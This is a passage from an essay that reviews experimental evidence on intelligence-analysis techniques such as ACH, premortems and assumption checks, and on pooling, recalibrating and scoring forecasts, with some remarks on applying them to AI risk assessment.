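The scenario listed the four hypotheses, and all 25 untrained analysts identified every one, as did 23 of the 25 ACH users, so ACH could not have improved coverage of the hypotheses. The evidence was easier to overlook, and 23 of the ACH users took account of all 12 attributes, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts (p = .034). This advantage might be larger when analysts have hundreds of reports to read, but nobody has shown that.

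Karvetski and Mandel largely answered the complaint about exact percentages with their graffiti experiment, which used verbal probabilities and informants of doubtful reliability and still showed no clear benefit. But the participants were members of the public and had even less training than the UK analysts.

The intelligence organisation's own trainers taught the half-day class, using material based on Heuer and Pherson's book, so the experiment tested ACH roughly as that organisation would have gone on to use it. A longer course might work better, but it would cost more, and its advocates would need evidence that it does. Brief training can change how analysts reason, at least for a while, as Mandel found with a short lesson on laying out probability problems.

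The analysts' inexperience could count either way. In the experiment on the USS Iowa explosion, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people who had never worked as analysts, which suggests that novices are the most likely to benefit. But experienced analysts can propose hypotheses that a novice would miss, and they have no chance to do so when the region is invented.

The best objection is that the analysts worked alone. Heuer argued that ACH helps groups see where they disagree and keep the disagreement impersonal. In reply, Dhami and colleagues point to an experiment with nine three-person teams of students who shared an ACH matrix. Confirmation bias persisted, and it was stronger in teams whose members had started with similar beliefs. But every team used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been worse without it, and whether ACH helps groups is still an open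 question.

Mandel and colleagues report that two of them have repeatedly met practitioners with a "nothing to lose" attitude to the techniques. They calculate that an ACH user picked at random from their experiment had a 62% chance of being less accurate than an untrained analyst picked at random. That is another way of expressing the same small difference in error, which could be due to chance. It therefore doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but it does mean that nobody can assume ACH is harmless.

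The defenders' best result on accuracy comes from two controlled experiments that Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ran with analysts at the military's regional intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other, which is weak evidence that the techniques improve accuracy in general.

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, Folker reasoned that if intelligence analysis is an art, agencies should measure the accuracy of people's intuition, select those with the best records and educate them further. If it is a science, they should train analysts to choose the right method for each problem. Folker thought that agencies had neglected the scientific side. But measuring people's accuracy and selecting the best, as the forecasting tournaments later did, is also scientific.

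Judgments about AI differ from the tribes problem in several ways, and not all of them help the techniques' defenders. These comparisons are inferences, because none of the experiments concerned AI. Unlike participants in the tribes problem, an AI assessor isn't given a complete list of hypotheses. The true explanation for a model's behaviour, or the way it might cause harm, may be one that no one has thought of. The UK results provide almost no evidence about whether ACH would help an assessor think of it.

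It is more doubtful that missing base rates count in ACH's favour. Even without population figures, an assessor has to start with some view of how plausible each explanation is. The matrix omits that view, just as it omits base rates, and the omission is harder to notice when there are no figures.

The experiments are more relevant to judging AI risk when the evidence is correlated. Several tests of an AI model may share the same prompts or the same automated grader, so one flaw can make all their results wrong. Suppose that each of three results is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds that it is safe by 27 if they are independent, but only by three if they all carry the same information. Treating overlapping results as independent therefore overstates the evidence, and ACH users made this kind of mistake in the experiment with overlapping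 reports.

### Whether the techniques bring more possibilities into view

The most direct evidence on coverage in real intelligence work comes from a pilot review by Artner and colleagues at RAND. They read 63 finished papers for signs of a structured technique, then used the US intelligence community's official standards for analysis to compare the papers that showed such signs with those that didn't.

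| Papers | Number read | Used a technique | Techniques used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
| DIA and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

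In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for rival hypotheses. Indicators are observable signs of which way events are heading. In a "what if" exercise, which resembles a premortem, analysts suppose an event has happened and work out how it could have come about. None of the 18 papers visibly used ACH.

The papers that used a technique considered a broader range of outcomes. Those that didn't usually forecast only that the present situation or trend would continue, and often left their assumptions unstated. The reviewers also rated the technique papers somewhat higher for logical argument and for separating assumptions from conclusions, but not for describing the quality of their sources. They praised many of the papers written without a technique.

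This doesn't show that the techniques caused the difference. A paper built around alternative scenarios will contain alternative scenarios, so part of the result is true by definition. The analysts also chose whether to use a technique. Every paper that used one dealt mainly with future developments, where it is natural to consider alternatives, rather than with factual questions about the past or present. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique when they made their judgments. Some of the other analysts may also have checked their assumptions or brainstormed without mentioning it, although Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely in most of the CIA papers.

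Coulthart (2015) surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and one in three said they never used the techniques. Use was associated with training and with a belief in the techniques' value. It was not significantly associated with time pressure (p = .74), although many of the people the RAND team interviewed complained that the techniques take too long. If trained and motivated analysts are more likely to use the techniques, their papers might be better even without them.

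Artner and colleagues didn't examine whether the papers turned out to be accurate. They regarded the review as a demonstration of how to do a larger one, and said its conclusions didn't apply to intelligence papers in general. The intelligence community didn't fund a continuation.

Research from outside intelligence supports two older techniques, brainstorming and devil's advocacy (assigning one person to argue against the favoured view). Coulthart assessed 12 structured techniques using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for only brainstorming, devil's advocacy and ACH. A 2023 review covering the same three techniques also found support for the first two, but none for ACH.

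The evidence on ACH clearly favours the sceptics. Mandel and colleagues say that Coulthart, in a later article, called the evidence for ACH "highly credible" when it was equivocal at best, and experiments since then have not strengthened it. Coulthart also concluded that weighing the evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which weakens the case for ACH because its scoring rule is based mainly on counting the evidence against each hypothesis.

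The support for brainstorming also needs qualifying, because Coulthart found that face-to-face collaboration makes people less creative. A small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. When other researchers compared groups that talk together with the same number of people working alone, the people working alone produced more ideas in total, not counting duplicates. A team that wants wide coverage should therefore have its members write their own lists before anyone speaks, as Klein's instructions for the premortem require.

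The evidence on devil's advocacy is mixed. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. But Artner and colleagues cite academic work in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred. This may be because people discount objections from someone who is only playing a part, then feel reassured because they have heard the other side. If so, it would be better to find someone who really disagrees than to appoint a devil's advocate.

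Brainstorming may produce more ideas without producing better ones, and neither review shows that it leads to more accurate forecasts. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answered that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures a policymaker might face, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defence of scenarios as a planning aid, but it also means that anyone who writes several scenarios about AI should not use the exercise to estimate how likely each one is.

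### Whether others can check the reasoning

A structured assessment can help its readers even if the technique doesn't make the analyst more accurate. Gustafson argues that a commander who receives an estimate with explicit assumptions, defined indicators and a written evaluation of the alternatives can judge how robust the estimate is. The UK experiment provides some support for this argument and several reasons to doubt it.

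The ACH users recorded more of the information that a reader would want. Twenty of the 25 took some account of how well each item of evidence distinguished between the hypotheses, compared with eight of the untrained analysts. Eighteen of the ACH users named at least one future observation that would bear on their conclusion. They named 68 in total, with roughly equal numbers that would support the conclusion and count against it. The comparison favors the ACH group, because the researchers told them to carry out these steps and let the others work as they liked. But much of the purpose of a procedure is to get people to write down things they would otherwise omit.

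The ACH users left worse records of their reasoning than the untrained analysts did. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The researchers could assess the work of nine untrained analysts, of whom four scored the evidence consistently and none reached a conclusion that contradicted their working. A reader who relied on one of the nine mismatched matrices would have misunderstood why the analyst reached that conclusion.

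Defenders could fairly respond that the matrices exposed these mistakes. Dhami and colleagues could compare the conclusion with the working for every ACH user, but for only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts. The other nine may have been just as inconsistent without leaving any sign of it. So ACH made reasoning easier to check in that more of it was on paper, and a checker would have found many mistakes to correct.

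Other evidence suggests that a technique can leave out the important part of the reasoning. In most of the scenario papers that Artner and colleagues examined in the 2013 sample, the analysts didn't explain how they arrived at the scenarios. A 2014 CIA paper said that two factors would be decisive but didn't explain why it chose those two. Artner and colleagues also cite a critic, Tim van Gelder, who argued that ACH requires a great many judgments that rest on unstated assumptions. An entry of −2 in an ACH matrix shows that an analyst thought a report was highly inconsistent with a hypothesis, but it doesn't show why the analyst thought so.

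One response has been to add the missing arguments. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 students used either ordinary ACH or a version that also prompted them for their premises and critical questions about each argument. Students using the extended version considered more material, stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a more repeatable way. The result is preliminary because the sample was so small, and it is unclear whether the extra prompts reduce bias or improve accuracy. Still, for an organisation that mainly wants reasoning its reviewers can examine, the result is more encouraging than anything in the research on the standard matrix.

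### What premortems do

The premortem has a better record than ACH, though people often exaggerate it. In his original article, Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But the experimenters counted the reasons without assessing their quality, as *The premortem*, an online guide to the research, points out. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered it only possible. If a team lists 13 ways a project could fail instead of ten, the extra three may or may not include an important one.

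Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A measure of confidence can't show whether they had repaired the plan or only felt that they had.

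*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students considering a university's plan for responding to a security breach. The premortem reduced confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference. The researchers took this as a sign that working in a group does no harm, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

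The best evidence on the quality of the ideas comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which the online guide describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics who didn't know which technique each team had used rated the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the proposed changes for creativity and usefulness.

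The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against serious problems that the project's planners had missed. The premortem teams were better at finding these too. This is a much better test than counting reasons, because it compares what people imagined with what actually went wrong. But it used a single scenario, and with only about ten teams for each technique, a few unusually good ones could have had a large influence.

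Three experiments in a 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University had more mixed results. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the other half. They committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach when they used the premortem, and they took no longer to plan or finish. This is one of the few results about how well people carried out a plan. In the second experiment, 72 people gave similar numbers of reasons and solutions whether they used a premortem or imagined a worst case, although the kinds of reasons differed. In the third, 82 people considered an unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case exercise.

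The largest set of studies is also the least favourable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants made predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined failing and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined succeeding, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

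The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. It also led people to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort, and it did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. Gandhi and colleagues call the shift in blame a self-serving bias. Some of it may have been realistic, since people predicting a basketball playoff can't control the players. But people explained the same kind of outcome differently depending on whether they had imagined a failure or a success. A person who attributes a future failure to bad luck has little reason to prepare for it.

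These results need not contradict the torpedo experiment. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, while the engineers were criticising someone else's plan and had been told to recommend changes. Klein's full procedure likewise ends with a manager revising the plan. A person who only imagines failure may finish less confident and no better prepared, so the revision is probably the most important step for an organisation to keep.

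Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who had too much of it. Suppose someone gives a probability p of success to plans that succeed a fraction q of the time. Their average Brier score will be:

average Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the plans succeed 60% of the time and a planner says 90%, the score is 0.33. A premortem that lowers the planner's estimate to 70% improves the score to 0.25. But if the plans succeed 90% of the time and a more cautious planner says 80%, the score is 0.10, and the same 20-point drop worsens it to 0.18.

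This matters in practice because experts aren't always overconfident. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research by Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. An exercise that made those analysts more hesitant would have made their forecasts worse. An organisation therefore needs to know which way its people usually err before it uses premortems to correct probabilities. This knowledge is less important if the purpose is to find faults in a plan, because catching a real problem may justify an hour spent on an imaginary one.

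Klein also claims that the premortem makes it safe for people with doubts to speak up. His examples, such as the algorithm that was too slow for field laptops, are believable, but they are stories chosen by the technique's inventor. Gallop and Bischoff did observe how often team members offered different perspectives and criticised each other's ideas, and they attributed part of the premortem's success to the differing views it brought out. Most participants in the other experiments were students or people answering questions online, with no manager in the room and no job at risk, so those experiments can't show whether a premortem would persuade a junior employee to criticise a plan that the boss wants to approve.

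### The missing evidence on key assumptions checks

There is almost no direct evidence on whether key assumptions checks work. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment that isolates the technique. Klein's complaint that no data support listing assumptions still appears to be right.

RAND's pilot review describes one thorough check of assumptions. A CIA paper on a high-priority subject identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each, it set out the evidence for and against, what the analysts did not know, what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and whether it might have stopped being true. An appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on that assumption. Artner and colleagues thought the check made the analysis effective and helped the analysts discuss a range of outcomes, but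 they doubted it would suit a senior reader who wanted a single answer.

Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers, by contrast, opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. The reviewers also found a council memo that rested on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge. They thought explicitly checking the assumption would have improved the memo. That is plausible, but the reviewers had already spotted the weakness, and the analysts might have listed the assumption and still believed it.

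The UK experiment comes closest to a controlled result. Most of the ACH users, but only one untrained analyst, tested whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions or evidence. People evidently question their assumptions more often when a procedure includes that step. But the ACH users were no more accurate, and the researchers didn't test this step separately from the rest of ACH, so the result can't show whether the questioning helped.

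Researchers could test the key assumptions check without much difficulty. They could give several teams an argument with a hidden false premise, ask half of them to do the check, and see which teams found the premise and changed their conclusion. Until someone does this, the case for the technique is that it takes little effort and that people may be more likely to question an assumption once they have written it down, which is reasonable but unproven.

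## The case for pooling, recalibrating and scoring judgments

Key assumptions checks, ACH and premortems change how people think before they reach a judgment. Several of the sceptics would put more effort into what happens afterwards, when an organisation can adjust an analyst's probabilities so that they add up, average them with other people's, and grade them once the outcomes are known. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (2015), a review of the research, recommended that intelligence agencies regularly measure the accuracy of their forecasts, correct them for known biases, and select, train and put into teams the people who make them.

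Pooling, recalibrating and scoring judgments have much better evidence behind them than ACH does, and most of it comes from forecasts of real events. The case for them is partly a reply to managers who say that dropping structured techniques would leave analysts with only intuition. In the studies, though, researchers often tested several methods together, and some of the gains would have appeared even if the forecasters had known nothing.

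### Making the numbers add up

Coherentization adjusts a set of probabilities as little as possible so that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Exactly one of the hypotheses must be true, so the numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. The smallest correction, measured as the straight-line distance between the old set of numbers and the new one, takes an equal share of the excess from each:

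{0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3} → {0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25}

The distance here is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, which also measures how incoherent the analyst was. A simpler method divides each number by the total, giving about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25.

The researchers who tested ACH on 50 UK analysts applied the smallest-distance correction to the analysts' answers about the four tribes. This cut the mean absolute error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each answer by the total instead gave a slightly lower error of 0.13. Neither method required retraining the analysts or asking them to reconsider their answers. Accuracy improved most for the ACH users, whose totals had been furthest from 1.

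The correction adds no knowledge about the tribes, though, and it doesn't change each analyst's ranking of them. The analysts' probabilities averaged 41% per tribe, but four probabilities that add up to 1 must average 25%. The correction removed this overestimate. When the researchers applied it to randomly generated answers, it cut the error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the real analysts. An analyst who wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, about the same as the real analysts had after correction.

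Coherentization is still worth using because it takes almost no effort and removes logical inconsistencies among an assessor's probabilities. But it only works on answers that are logically connected, so it can't improve the judgment of an assessor who gives only a single probability of an AI catastrophe.

### When averaging helps

The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original 0.23. Most of the benefit of averaging came from very small groups. Adding a second analyst, and then a third, made a lower error significantly more likely, but adding further analysts one at a time did not. An agency could therefore get much of the gain by asking three analysts the same question.

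Some of this improvement also required no knowledge. Averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, because their average approaches 25% for each tribe. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something. As the groups grew, the ranking in the analysts' averages became steadily more accurate, while the ranking in the averages of random answers did not. Individual analysts evidently knew a little about which tribes were likelier, and averaging made this clearer by cancelling some of their mistakes.

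Mistakes cancel only if people make different ones. In this invented example, the evidence justifies a probability of 60%:

| Analyst | Independent errors | With a shared error added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 90% |
| D | 75% | 95% |
| Average | 60% | 80% |

With independent errors, the four analysts are wrong by 12.5 percentage points on average, but the average of their estimates is exactly right. If all four trust the same misleading report, which raises every estimate by 20 points, the average of their estimates is wrong by 20 points. The typical analyst is wrong by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

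More people would not solve this. If everyone's error has a shared part of size s and an independent part of typical size d, then for n people:

expected squared error of the average = s² + d²/n

Suppose s is 10 points and d is 20, again invented numbers. The typical error is about 22 points for one person, 14 for four people and 11 for 25, and it never falls below 10, however large the crowd. A second source of information may therefore help more than another 20 people who have read the first one. The same should apply to AI, where many forecasters rely on the same few published test results, although that is an inference from the arithmetic.

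The researchers also tried giving more weight to the more coherent analysts. This did slightly worse than equal weighting, although it had helped in earlier studies of general-knowledge questions. They suggest that in those studies coherence identified the people who knew more facts, whereas the tribes problem gave everyone the same facts.

Group members can also exchange views before anyone averages their forecasts. In the Delphi method, people forecast separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their forecasts over several rounds. According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, the Delphi method improves accuracy about as much as other ways of organising a group, most of which are quicker.

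### What the forecasting tournaments tested

The IARPA tournaments provide much stronger evidence than the tribes problem because the questions concerned real events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also ran randomised experiments among its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, but leader boards showed who was doing best.

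In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The project also assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team that shared news and arguments on a website. Others traded in a prediction market. In the second year, the project put the 60 best performers from the first year into five teams of superforecasters.

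The table shows the second year's average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
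| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Training had a modest effect. Over the four years of the tournament, trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones. That is a good result for less than an hour of training, especially as the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting season of eight months or more.

Some of the training resembled structured techniques. The probability course taught people to find a class of similar past events and start from its base rate, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. The scenario course taught people to consider more possible futures, to explore and challenge their assumptions, and to make sure their probabilities did not add up to more than 1. The scenario course was very similar to training that intelligence agencies already gave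 their analysts.

Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, and Mellers and colleagues found that probability training helped more. When the project later looked at 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions, it found no difference between the courses. Probability training improved accuracy by 10% and scenario training by 11%. This is probably the best evidence that something like a structured technique can make forecasts more accurate. It doesn't show that a key assumptions check works, because challenging assumptions was only one part of the course and nobody tested it separately.

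In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each written explanation. Using base rates and comparisons with similar cases was associated with better forecasts, while using the principles drawn from political science was not. The forecasters chose which principles to use and which boxes to tick, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison of courses.

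Teams helped more than training did. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts did better than those working alone, and team members did better still. People who talk to each other come to share some mistakes, which is the argument for keeping their errors independent, but each member evidently gained more from the news and arguments they exchanged than they lost in independence. These scores measure the accuracy of individuals, so they don't show whether a team's average would beat the average of the same number of people working separately.

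The superforecasters had by far the best scores. If their success in the first year had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they avoided such a fall two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) likewise reports that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 participants, and that people with greater cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better.

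It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from selection alone. The project gave them an impressive title and talented teammates, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate these effects, the project would have had to leave some top performers working alone.

The project used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. The best version gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the combined probability away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Extremizing can help when forecasters have different information. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still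 70%. If both people had read the same report, 70% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake. An organisation therefore needs to know how far its forecasters' information overlaps before it chooses a formula.

None of these methods protects against surprises. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned about the same two scores. Neither forecast was necessarily unreasonable, and the less skilled group did better by luck,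 so scores don't mean much until a forecaster has a long record.

### Recalibration, feedback and instruction

Recalibration corrects a bias that shows up in past forecasts. Suppose that the events an agency's analysts call 75% likely actually happen 90% of the time. The agency can report 90% whenever the analysts write 75%, without changing how they work. The average Brier score on these questions, on the scale from 0 to 1, would then improve from 0.11 to 0.09.

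Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian strategic forecasts were underconfident. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were most hesitant on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. Making the forecasts more extreme afterwards removed much of the underconfidence.

The tournament's volunteers were overconfident. When they were certain of an outcome soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. A correction designed for the Canadian analysts' underconfidence would have made such forecasts worse. Extremizing can still improve the average forecast of an overconfident crowd, because averaging has already pulled the result towards the middle. An organisation therefore needs its own record of scored forecasts before it can recalibrate, and nobody has such a record for rare and severe harms from AI.

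Feedback is supposed to let people correct themselves. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated, and they all learn quickly and unambiguously whether they were right. fp21's review concludes that feedback has repeatedly improved forecasts. The tournament can't show how much feedback contributed, because every participant received scores. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make people significantly more accurate, so seeing a year of scores is apparently not enough. People who returned more often to the same question did better, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

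What an organisation grades also seems to affect how well its analysts forecast. fp21 cites research in which forecasters did better when they expected to be judged on their accuracy than on their process. This suggests a weakness in agencies that review whether analysts followed the right steps but seldom check whether they were right.

Instruction can improve probability judgments before any outcomes are known. In Mandel's short lesson on laying out probability problems, the 43 analysts learned to turn percentages into counts and draw them as a tree. In a standard medical example, 1% of women who have a routine scan have breast cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers and wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and eight of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103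 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. In an earlier study, 95 out of 100 physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high.

Before the lesson, the analysts' probabilities for two opposite possibilities added up to 0.91 on average, and afterwards to 0.99. The analysts who had done worst improved most. But the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The test problems also had equal base rates, so the study can't show that the analysts learned to use unequal ones, a step the ACH users in the UK got wrong. Mandel cites earlier experiments that suggest the benefit might last. People who had learned with similar diagrams did just as well five weeks to three months later, while people who had learned only the formula got worse.

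### A prediction market against intelligence reports

The tournaments mostly compared forecasting methods with one another, but an agency would also want to know whether any of them beats the reports it already produces. From 2010, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, in which analysts traded points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its forecasts with those in finished intelligence reports and found that the market's probabilities were, on average, 0.114 closer to the truth.

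The difficulty was that they had to put numbers on what the reports implied. For each of 99 questions, analysts from a group of five who had not worked on the reports gave their own forecast, read the report, and estimated what probability it conveyed. Later they updated both figures. In a reply, Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, reanalysed the data:

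| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimates, updated with later information | 0.238 |
| Readers' own updated forecasts | 0.150 |

The five readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market. Their updated forecasts were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .087). Mandel argues that the readers could not put their own opinions aside when they interpreted the reports. Their own forecasts correlated at .52 with the ones they attributed to the reports, and the readers who forecast best also attributed the most accurate forecasts to the reports. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' skill and the difficulty of extracting a number from prose more than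 the accuracy of the reports.

This is a serious objection, although some correlation is to be expected, because a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should often agree. Mandel also points out that traders chose their questions, decided when to update and got clear feedback, while the analysts who wrote the reports had none of these advantages. So even if the market really was more accurate, that would not prove that pooling was the cause. Mandel doesn't conclude that prediction markets are useless, and proposes a fairer test in which traders and analysts using ordinary methods answer the same questions. The evidence that averaging and training help doesn't depend on this comparison, but the claim that a crowd beats finished intelligence reports loses much of its support.

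### Why the agencies did not adopt crowd forecasting

The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but analysts cited it in only an estimated 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. None knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the Good Judgment Project's in finished reports, although the agencies circulated the project's training course.

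The most common explanation, which 60% of the interviewees gave, was bureaucratic. No agency had the job of running such a system. The National Intelligence Council took over running the market, then returned it to IARPA, which decided that operating a finished product was outside its research mission. Some interviewees also thought that middle managers had good reason to fear crowd forecasts, which give a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior analyst's, and records of scores, which show who was wrong.

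Fifty-six percent mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, and another said the tools aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Forty-eight percent said that people didn't know how well the forecasts performed. Only 8% blamed a lack of transparency, though when asked what a report should include, several wanted to see the reasons behind a probability.

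Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and professional contacts, so their views may not be typical, and they could only say what they believed the obstacles were. Still, inaccuracy probably doesn't explain the market's fate, since the same agencies taught ACH for years without evidence that it made analysts more accurate. Part of ACH's appeal may be that it doesn't produce a score that others can hold against analysts.

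Many interviewees thought the system needed a senior official to champion it. Sixty per cent favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat such a requirement as a formality, which is also a risk with compulsory structured techniques.

### What written reasons add to a score

If reasoning quality predicts accuracy, a reader could use a forecaster's explanation to decide how much to trust a forecast before anyone can score it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using 55,463 forecasts from the IARPA tournaments, each with a written explanation. They had GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, rate the explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as use of statistics, extreme confidence and oversimplification.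 They then combined the ratings into a single score that predicted accuracy as well as possible.

The score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The second correlation is higher because luck matters less over many questions. Past accuracy was the best guide to a forecaster's results in the next season, with an average correlation of .70, compared with .55 for the explanations. For individual forecasts, the explanations were a slightly better guide than past accuracy (.16 against .13).

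Explanations were more useful for spotting bad forecasts than for identifying excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation score, accuracy rose sharply across the lowest three groups and hardly changed after that. Explanations are therefore of limited use in averaging forecasts. Keeping only the forecasters with the best explanations or the best past records improved the crowd's average. Selecting individual forecasts by their explanations helped little, especially when the researchers used the median, which already reduces the influence of extreme errors.

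Human readers did worse than the model on the tournament data. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with .23 for the model's score on the same explanations. The raters strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was unrelated to accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the model saw the probability along with the explanation, and whether the two matched was one of the most useful signs of accuracy. In a newer forecasting study with different questions, human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than the model's score did (.19 against .16), though the score was still better at identifying accurate forecasters.

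These results complicate the argument that structured techniques help readers by showing an analyst's reasoning. Visible reasoning does contain information about accuracy, but readers who reward length may miss it, and a completed ACH matrix or a long list of assumptions can impress them simply because it is long. A scoring system like the one Karvetski and colleagues built could help reviewers identify weak forecasts from people with no track record. But they built it using thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody can yet check whether it would work on questions that may never have known outcomes, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe.

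## The case that probabilities alone are not enough, and for combining the methods

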